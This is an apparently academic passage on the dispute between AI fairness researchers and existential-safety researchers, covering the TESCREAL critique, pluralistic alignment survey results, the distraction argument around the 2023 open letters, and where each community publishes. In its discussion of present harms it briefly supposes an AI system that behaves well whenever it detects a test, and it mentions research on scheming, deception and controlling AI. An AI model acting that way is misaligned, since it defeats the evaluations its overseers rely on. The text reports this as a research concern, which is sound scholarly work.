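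The weak step in this argument is the inference from shared funders to shared blame. People who paid for research on extinction also invested in AI companies, but this doesn't show that the research led to the companies' products or served the companies' interests. But OpenAI and Anthropic both presented safety as part of their purpose, so Gebru did not invent the connection between safety research and AI companies.

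When an effective altruist reposted the Wired essay on the movement's forum, one reader replied that Gebru was right about present harms but wrong to think investors had captured safety research. This reader thought the best response was to work on the harms she had listed. Another reader called such articles "bad-faith hit-pieces" that used "the language of wokeism". That reply was also an attempt at expulsion, because it gave readers a reason to ignore the critic without examining the criticism.

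Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the attack into a historical argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they had coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for that magazine. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology, for example by greatly extending their lives. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

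*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the history that Gebru and Torres tell. Followers of Francis Galton wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. This first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movement that followed a second wave. They trace the seven TESCREAL ideologies back to the first wave through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed.

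Gebru and Torres also say that the communities around these ideologies overlap and share an expectation that AI will bring either paradise or doom. They quote discriminatory remarks by prominent members and describe a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to the first eugenicists. They add that billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them. They conclude that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets its builders call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products.

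*Against TESCREALISM* objects that this commits the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from. Having an ancestor who was a eugenicist does not make someone a eugenicist. The same essay calls the grouping guilt by association, because two movements can share members without sharing ideas. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, adds that effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism and extropianism. The coffee robot example does not depend on wanting to enhance human beings, so a safety researcher can accept it and reject all seven ideologies.

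Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. Their main claim is about what caused the race to build AGI, so the charge of genetic fallacy doesn't apply to it. But the claim needs evidence that companies would have behaved differently without the ideologies, since the prospect of enormous profits might have been enough to motivate them. Their label also covers people who want opposite things, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster, and the rationalists at MIRI, who want development to stop.

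The argument from ancestry would also count against fairness research, because every bias audit depends on statistics. Galton also helped to found modern statistics, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, includes an article on how eugenics shaped the field. Yet nobody thinks this makes *Gender Shades* suspect. Ancestry can be a reason to look for inherited prejudice, but it can't show that a method or an argument is wrong.

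Their best argument, which does not depend on history, is about testing. According to their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, engineers can evaluate a system that has a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A tester can check whether a translation program translates, but there is no complete list of things to check for a machine that is supposed to do anything. Developers can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, though passing those tests would leave many other dangers unexamined. Soares and Fallenstein had also doubted that tests alone would be enough. MIRI and these critics now agree that companies should not be trying to build AGI.

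The TESCREAL argument is expulsion in Gieryn's sense, but it also contains this substantive disagreement. Gebru and Torres define safety by the standards of ordinary engineering and place AGI companies outside it, and their account of eugenics gives readers another reason to distrust anyone connected with the idea of AGI. However, Gebru does not seem to have changed her views to suit the contest. After a large AI conference in 2016, where she had counted six Black people among about 8,500, she wrote that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community".

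### Pluralistic alignment

Meanwhile, other researchers were bringing the concerns of fairness research into AI companies and alignment research. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, listed 21 risks, starting with discrimination and toxic language. They included the risk that models would work less well for some groups than for others, and wrote that measuring and reducing the risks would require the fair inclusion of affected communities. They took up fairness as a subject more than they claimed the word "alignment", but they put fairness first on a list from one of the companies most associated with AGI.

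Fairness researchers claimed the word "alignment" most clearly in the phrase "pluralistic alignment". In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that training on human feedback fits a model to an average person and treats the differences between people as noise. They described three kinds of pluralistic model as alternatives. When asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an "Overton" model sets out all the reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from a requested point of view, such as a Buddhist's or a utilitarian's. A "distributional" model, asked many times, gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

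Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training makes models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. A model trained to predict internet text does best if it produces each opinion about as often as people write it. But a model trained on human feedback may earn the most reward by always giving the answer raters prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

To test this, they compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's answers, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P be the share of people who choose each answer, Q the model's probability of choosing it, and M the average of the two. The distance is

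d(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. The two sums measure how far the people and the model each are from the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if people and model answer in the same proportions, and 1 if they never give the same answer.

Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question and 40% say no. The distance between their answers and those of a model that says yes 70% of the time is about 0.09. For a model that says yes 98% of the time, it is about 0.43. Both models favour the majority's answer, so a test based only on the most popular answer would score them the same.

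The surveys covered opinions in several countries, and a personality questionnaire had 120 items. Sorensen and colleagues averaged the results over five wordings of the prompt. The table gives the distances for three of the models before and after alignment training.

| Model | Opinions in Japan | Opinions in the United States | Personality questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 0.33 before, 0.51 after | 0.36 before, 0.52 after | 0.29 before, 0.56 after |
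| LLaMA2 (13B) | 0.40 before, 0.55 after | 0.37 before, 0.53 after | 0.42 before, 0.46 after |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 before, 0.43 after | 0.40 before, 0.42 after | 0.60 before, 0.44 after |

In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the model was further from the human answers after alignment training than before. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the researchers advised caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm how the two versions they had were related. Japan and the United States were only 0.26 apart, and every model was further than that from both countries even before alignment training.

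These results come from answers to multiple-choice questions, and Sorensen and colleagues called their evidence initial. Someone also has to choose which population to compare the model with, and a greater distance from that population is not always a fault. If many people in the population are prejudiced, a model that matches their distribution of views perfectly will be prejudiced in the same proportion. The hiring screener did roughly this when it copied the employer's past ratings.

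They suggested another method that makes such choices visible. Developers pick a jury, estimate how each member would rate an answer, and combine the ratings with a formula that includes a number that sets how much inequality matters. Suppose three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. With the number set to zero, the formula takes the plain average, and the first answer wins by 6.3 to 5.7. At the other extreme, only the lowest rating counts, and the second answer wins by 5 to 1. Fairness researchers have long asked whose preferences developers average away, and this method requires developers to answer by choosing the jury and the number.

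Techniques have arrived more slowly than definitions. In Modular Pluralism, a main model combines the outputs of several smaller ones, each representing a community. *VITAL* (2025) tested it on health questions and found that prompting an ordinary model covered the range of views better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Some of the data would worry a fairness researcher. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of feedback from 1,500 simulated users, who can't object if the simulation stereotypes the minority they represent.

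Looking only at a model's answers can also hide whose values it follows. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models make decisions for different organisations. In one domain, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though some models followed an organisation's own way of deciding much more closely than others. An employer could therefore see a sensible shortlist and not know that the model had ignored the company's hiring policy.

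Other projects have consulted real people. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a Stanford workshop that brought the two communities together. There, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a set of rules for a model, which members of the public had helped to write online. Training with these rules led to modestly better results on tests of bias than training with rules written by researchers. Two researchers from Google DeepMind had drawn up rules with focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", argued that the formal case for worrying about badly chosen goals is also a case for letting more people help to choose them.

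Pluralistic alignment is expansion, because it brings the question of whose values count into a field that had often set it aside. It is less clear who did the expanding, since Sorensen and colleagues were mostly computer scientists who presented their paper at a general machine-learning conference, and several of the participatory projects came from AI companies. Under Abbott's theory, this would be a doubtful victory for fairness researchers, because their question now has a place in alignment research but other people do much of the work on it. Whoever benefits, the expansion also has a good technical reason, which is that averaging discards information about how people disagree.

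Snoswell warned in 2023 against trying to solve safety by collecting feedback from more people without leaving room for bigger questions. For example, a jury that rates a hiring system's answers can make them fairer to applicants, but it isn't asked whether the employer should use the system at all.

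## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

In the spring of 2023 the dispute between the two communities moved from research papers into newspapers, where it mostly took the form of the distraction argument. This argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention, money and political will away from the harms AI already does. The worry appears earlier in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews published in 2022, in which one scholar remarks that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

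### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and governments to step in if the companies refused.

The letter covered subjects from both communities. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs, or come to outnumber and replace human minds. They wanted outside audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. "Aligned" was one of eight qualities they wanted AI to have, listed between "robust" and "trustworthy". The first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots" alongside books by Bostrom and Russell to support the claim that AI poses profound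 risks to society.

The AI moratorium letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender co-wrote. Gebru and Bender criticised the letter on Twitter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities served the supporters of the institute behind it, which had Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Émile Torres gave a short form of the TESCREAL argument, saying that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, and now the same people were alarmed at how fast it was coming.

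The Future of Life Institute answered on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It called discrimination, bias, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", and described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also suggested measuring a model's power by the computing used to train it, which partly addressed Mitchell's first complaint.

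The main text of the letter never mentions discrimination or bias, but nine days later the institute put them first in its list of harms. Gieryn's theory would predict this kind of broadening in response to critics. However, the letter had covered propaganda and lost jobs from the beginning, and the institute had supported laws and standards on present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. The change of emphasis is therefore weak evidence of boundary-work at most.

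A second statement followed on 30 May, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At least a few signatories worked on subjects that fairness researchers would recognise as their own, including Marian Croak, Google's vice-president for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

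The company chiefs' signatures made critics more suspicious. An essay in Undark asked why the people building and profiting from AI were leading the warnings about its existential risk, and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with present harms. A Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

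The third statement, in October 2025, went beyond a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* puts human extinction last in a list of concerns that also includes national security. About 65,000 people signed within the month, and the institute has since counted more than 134,000.

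The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* highlights Russell, Bengio and Hinton among the signatories, along with the singer Kate Bush, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. It highlights no "Stochastic Parrots" author and no other leading fairness researcher. The institute chose the names for publicity, so the selection does not show that fairness researchers refused to sign. Gebru and Torres had argued that companies should not be trying to build AGI, so the call for a ban is hard to assign to one side of the old dispute.

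The press has also changed how it describes the sides. In August 2022, Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described AI ethicists and alignment researchers as two camps that sometimes strongly disliked each other. A year later, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions. In March 2026, Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) placed Silicon Valley opinion between two poles, with accelerationists at one end, and focused on the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, rejected the picture of two opposing sides. Its illustration shows Gebru, Hinton, Bannon, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

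Four articles are a small sample, and one covers only Silicon Valley. Still, fairness researchers were half of the debate in the 2022 coverage and one group among several in 2026. Extinction talk may have crowded them out, or presidents' advisers, populists and rival companies may simply have joined an argument that used to be among researchers.

### The argument, step by step

Writers who make the distraction argument seldom spell it out. It needs four premises:

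1. The attention, money and political will available for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Extinction talk uses some of them.
3. What it uses would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms have the stronger claim.

The first three premises are claims about cause and effect, which evidence could confirm or refute. The fourth is a judgement about priorities, and the word "distraction" already assumes it, because calling something a distraction implies that it matters less than what it draws attention from. Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth will conclude that extinction talk moves resources to where they should have been all along.

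Some versions of the argument are milder. In Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, and it objects to hopes that AI will save humanity as much as to the fears. This counts in its favour, because a group that only wanted to discredit existential safety researchers would not have needed to criticise the optimists too.

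### How limited is the pool?

Attention is limited at any moment, but the amount people give to AI can change. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a month on AI, 60 of them about present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Extinction warnings then make AI a bigger story, and the paper runs 200 articles a month, 80 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number has risen by 20. Fairness researchers could cite the smaller share as evidence that extinction talk distracts from present harms, while safety researchers could cite the larger number as evidence that it doesn't.

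Häggström thinks the perceived conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that it comes from imagining that they compete for one fixed supply of attention and resources.

This seems right about public concern and partly right about newspapers. It is less convincing where someone has to divide limited time or money. If a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for AI, or a funder has ten fellowships, giving more to one topic leaves less for the others. The supply can also shrink, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first partly because researchers were facing tighter resources. The first premise is therefore weak for the public as a whole but strong for committees, grant rounds and ministers' diaries, which would provide the best evidence about distraction.

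### What extinction talk uses

Extinction warnings took up attention. The pause letter got intense coverage, and according to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk was soon being discussed at the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed in November 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives the most thorough philosophical treatment of the distraction argument. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In the paper's version of the argument, which has different premises from the four above, extinction talk raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do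 not exist yet. The paper examines whether each effect is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They accept that investment was rising fast. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its success could have caused both the investment and the fear. They are probably right about the main cause, though a frightening story can attract investors as well as a product launch can. Venture capital for chatbots was very unlikely to have gone to bias audits instead, so this part of the argument has little bearing on whether fairness research lost anything.

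On executives, they reply that rich industries have always been prominent in policy debates, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. Executives who exaggerated a danger would also risk earlier regulation by frightened politicians. This answers the claim that extinction talk gave the companies their power, but not quite the Undark essay's point that the companies prefer one kind of warning to another. A firm could welcome talk of rules for future superintelligence while resisting rules for the software it sells now.

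Bristow and colleagues, more careful than either side, observe that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true. If so, proof that a company was doing this would not help anyone estimate the probability of extinction.

### What would have happened otherwise

The third premise gives the argument its force. The best-known test of that premise is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

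In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

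The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
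| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
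| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers, the effects on immediate harm should be negative, but only one of the seven is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. This is the largest effect in the table, but it narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, though the two studies are not perfectly comparable because participants rated every statement in the third and only one of each kind in the second. Distraction on this measure therefore seems possible but unlikely.

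Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought these harms were more likely. But they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally. This suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor tool for comparing extinction with harms like a biased loan decision.

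A more basic limit of the experiments is that they left out scarcity. Someone filling in a questionnaire can give every danger a ten, so worrying more about one doesn't require worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier studies to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. The control group also read nothing, so the experiments could only measure the effect of adding headlines. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may run in place of one about bias, and the experiments could not measure the effect of losing that second story.

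Critics also mostly have legislators and funders in mind, rather than readers like those in the study. A legislator can push only a few bills a year and hears from lobbyists, party leaders and voters. A foundation officer works within a budget and a strategy that trustees approved. Neither makes decisions based on how anxious they feel just after reading five headlines. Public concern could still influence them indirectly, since politicians follow polls, so the study does weaken the case that extinction talk might do damage in this way. But it didn't test whether extinction talk influences legislators and funders directly.

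Hoes told the University of Zurich's news service that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the existential safety side, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also complains that Hoes dismissed extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. That attitude makes the finding more credible, since a researcher who held it had no obvious wish to clear existential safety researchers of the charge.

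There is less evidence about institutions, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on indicators that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023. After the open letters, policymakers were still paying attention to present harms, Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving grants. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

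These indicators rule out a collapse. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. If searches for AI ethics rose by 20% but would have risen by 50% without the extinction headlines, Grunewald's figures would show growth even though the critics were right. He also looked within months of the letters, and foundations often plan their grants further ahead than that.

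The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument better, since it put existential risk first. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave habitat loss to national governments. The comparison is only partly convincing, because discrimination by AI isn't local in the way habitat loss is. Companies sell the same hiring and face-recognition software in dozens of countries.

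They also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. A year later he signed one law on AI companies' safety protocols and another on chatbots and suicide, so Californian lawmakers were able to address more than one kind of harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee's warning shows that the argument had reached legislators, but not that anyone had been distracted.

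Critics can point to Canada for a specific case of crowding out. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* reports that artists and civil liberties groups there had written two letters about AI regulation, and that neither got as much attention as the pause letter. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows which groups lost out. But a letter from Canadian artists would probably have got less attention than one signed by Elon Musk whatever the subject, and nobody knows how much coverage it would have got in a quiet week.

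Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", which is reasonable on the evidence so far, but they don't show that the claims are false. They concede that extinction talk could cause some distraction in practice. In their example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove bias and abuse from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would do nothing to reduce the risk. A team with only six months would have to choose between cleaning the data and working on extinction risk.

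### Which harms have the stronger claim

Nature's editors contrasted narratives about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks". By writing "actual", they assumed the fourth premise without arguing for it. Every risk is a possibility, including the risk that a hiring program will unfairly reject somebody tomorrow, and existential safety researchers think extinction is an actual risk too. The editors presumably meant that the probability of extinction is negligible, or that nobody can know it.

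If the risk of extinction is negligible, even a small diversion of attention from present harms is a waste. If it is not, the argument weakens quickly. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median respondent put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. These are guesses, and people who work in a field may overrate its importance. But a person who sincerely believed that figure would find it bizarre to be told to discuss something else. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

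Fairness researchers can defend attention to present harms without claiming that extinction is unlikely. People whom a system has already wronged can claim redress from whoever wronged them, and a larger danger elsewhere doesn't cancel that claim. Another objection concerns who ranks the dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some weight but questions wealthy countries' ranking, and points to Kenya, where political misinformation was a serious problem before language models existed.

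A third answer is that work on present harms also protects against future disasters. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a machine is more likely to cause mass death because it is flawed than because it is superintelligent, for example if a country gave an unreliable system control of nuclear weapons. Swoboda and colleagues agree that regulating present harms may lower existential risk. But the overlap has limits. A rule that makes companies test their products would help with faulty systems, but it might be useless against a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

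The disagreement about distraction comes mostly from the older disagreement about the risk of extinction. Two people who agreed on that risk would have little left to argue about, apart from the claims of people already harmed. But if one put the chance at one in a million and the other at one in ten, a study of Google searches would not settle their disagreement.

### The opposite charge

Existential safety researchers have a complaint with nearly the same structure. In 2022 Piper reported that many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at leading AI companies as "glorified public relations". In their view, the work let companies say they cared about ethics and avoid embarrassing mistakes, but did nothing to change the direction of AI development.

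Many of the ethicists partly agreed, telling Piper's readers in effect that they would love to do more but their employers did not treat their work as a priority. Meredith Whittaker, formerly of Google, had joked on Twitter that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from public relations, the lawyers and the company's partners in the Department of Defense to tell it. In surveys, most AI ethics experts said they did not expect the top companies to start putting moral and social concerns first.

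A company has little reason to push out people whose work only improves its image, so Google's treatment of its Ethical AI team indicates that at least some corporate ethics research challenged the company. But the episode also suggested to those who stayed that such research could put their jobs at risk. The charge is therefore strongest against the research that companies keep and advertise. It barely applies to fairness research at universities and independent institutes, and it does not apply to *Gender Shades*, which made Microsoft look bad while one of its authors worked there.

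Alignment work at companies is open to the same suspicion, as OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT illustrate. Piper notes that many alignment researchers voice this suspicion about their colleagues, some of whom build more powerful systems and say that doing so will teach them how to make such systems safe. Like Krueger's criticism of his colleagues, this points to real disagreement more than to boundary-work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that some people who work on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize, or just [do] not consider" the immediate problems.

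The second half of the charge is that ethics work does not address the main danger. Like the fourth premise of the distraction argument, this takes for granted which danger is the main one.

Piper attributed the hostility to scarcity. When public attention seems hard to come by, people see others' misguided projects as a threat because those projects appear to take support from their own. She compared AI unfavourably with climate science, where people who study today's heat waves do not usually condemn those who model the worst case decades ahead. But climate scientists largely agree on the basic mechanism of warming, while the two AI communities have no such agreement about superintelligence, so scarcity may explain the tone of their dispute better than the underlying disagreement.

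Häggström suggests that if there has to be a conflict, ethicists and safety researchers should join forces against the accelerationists. Given the press accounts of 2026, such an alliance looks more natural than it would have in 2022. The two groups would still have to decide what to ask for first, and sharing an opponent would not help them much with that decision.

### Evidence that would settle the charges

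Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims empirically wherever possible, and both charges could be tested much better than they have been.

The simplest way to improve tests of distraction would be to make people choose. Researchers could give participants $100 to divide among charities, some concerned with AI's present harms, some with extinction and some with neither, such as malaria charities, and see which receive less after participants read about extinction. If only the malaria charities receive less, the reading has not drawn money away from work on AI's present harms. A similar experiment could offer legislative staff a single briefing from a list of topics, which would come closer to testing the people who make policy.

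Records of past decisions would be even better evidence. A foundation's files might show that reviewers ranked an application on algorithmic discrimination above the funding cutoff one year and below it the next, with a note that the trustees now wanted work on catastrophic risk. A few dozen such cases would make the distraction argument very hard to dismiss. If the files instead showed that new money for existential safety came from donors who had never considered fairness research, the third premise would fail for funding, though it might still hold for newspaper coverage. Parliamentary calendars could similarly show whether extinction warnings displaced hearings on present harms, particularly in countries where a warning arrived unexpectedly after the agenda had been drawn up.

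Testing the charge that ethics teams are public relations requires evidence from inside companies. An ethics team is doing more than improving the company's image if it has delayed a profitable release or forced a change that cost money, but probably not if it has only written principles. Outsiders would need records of what the team recommended as well as what the company announced, and the same records for the team that works on extinction.

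## What co-authorship, citations and conference venues show

Published papers are much easier to study than companies' internal records. They show who worked together, where they published and whose work they cited. Several teams have used them to measure how far apart the two communities are, though papers reveal less about the reasons for that distance.

### Where each community publishes

In computer science, most peer-reviewed work appears at conferences. Besides FAccT, fairness researchers have AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also began in 2018. *Proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* describes organisers from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. The call for papers for the October 2026 meeting, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, describes AI systems as "infrastructural components" that shape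 government, work and social relations.

Existential safety researchers have no equivalent of FAccT or AIES. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for safety papers to compare with those from the two conferences, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. They extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and research groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI, MIRI and Redwood Research. Many of these papers are preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review. Other work appears only on the Alignment Forum, where the field also finds recruits.

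The two communities sometimes shared venues. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published "Corrigibility", an early paper on machines that let people correct them, at a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics".

Both communities also send papers to the large conferences on machine learning and language processing. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and had a language model classify them by title and abstract. They counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They counted it as ethics research if it was about harm to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

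| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Appeared at machine-learning or language conferences | 97.1% | 65.8% |
| Appeared at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity | 2.9% | 34.2% |
| Used automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Included a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

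Safety research made up 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 and overtook ethics research in 2025. About two-thirds of ethics papers appear at the same venues as safety papers, so fairness researchers have not withdrawn to their own conferences. Safety papers very rarely appear at the ethics conferences.

But the ethics papers at machine-learning conferences are not a representative sample of the field. Almost half of those at two leading ones, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, are about privacy, a subject that lends itself to mathematics. FAccT and AIES publish much more on governance, public participation and accountability. Machine-learning conferences either receive few papers on these subjects or accept few of them. These differences in subject, and the differences in method shown in the table, fit Knorr Cetina's idea of epistemic cultures. A researcher who interviews rejected job applicants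 and one who measures a model's internal workings might have trouble judging each other's papers even if neither wanted to exclude the other.

Conference papers also leave out much of what distinguishes existential safety research. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the safety total, whose main subject was controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. They were surprised, because fear of catastrophe is central to the field's public case. The count may be low partly because they excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, where researchers publish much of this work.

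Silva and Oduro were mainly concerned with research on racism. They found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55% of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Several papers on race concerned safety researchers' own tools, and found that toxicity filters, or alignment training itself, treated speakers of African American English worse. These papers nevertheless presented this as an ethics problem.

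Silva and Oduro partly guaranteed this result with rules that classified most work on social bias as ethics, so they also checked how each abstract described racial harm, whatever its category. Only 3 of the 254 used the vocabulary of safety. They argue that the boundary depends on whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. A less pointed explanation is that authors use the words their usual reviewers expect. Either way, a safety researcher who searched only for safety papers would probably miss evidence that a safety method was harming people.

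### Conferences for both

A few venues attract both kinds of work. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, has neither "ethics" nor "safety" in its name. It is small, with 130 papers in the collection that Roytburg and Miller examined, compared with 15,407 from NeurIPS. AAAI, a general AI conference, had a separate alignment track in 2025 and published the track's papers that April in a 586-page volume (AAAI, 2025).

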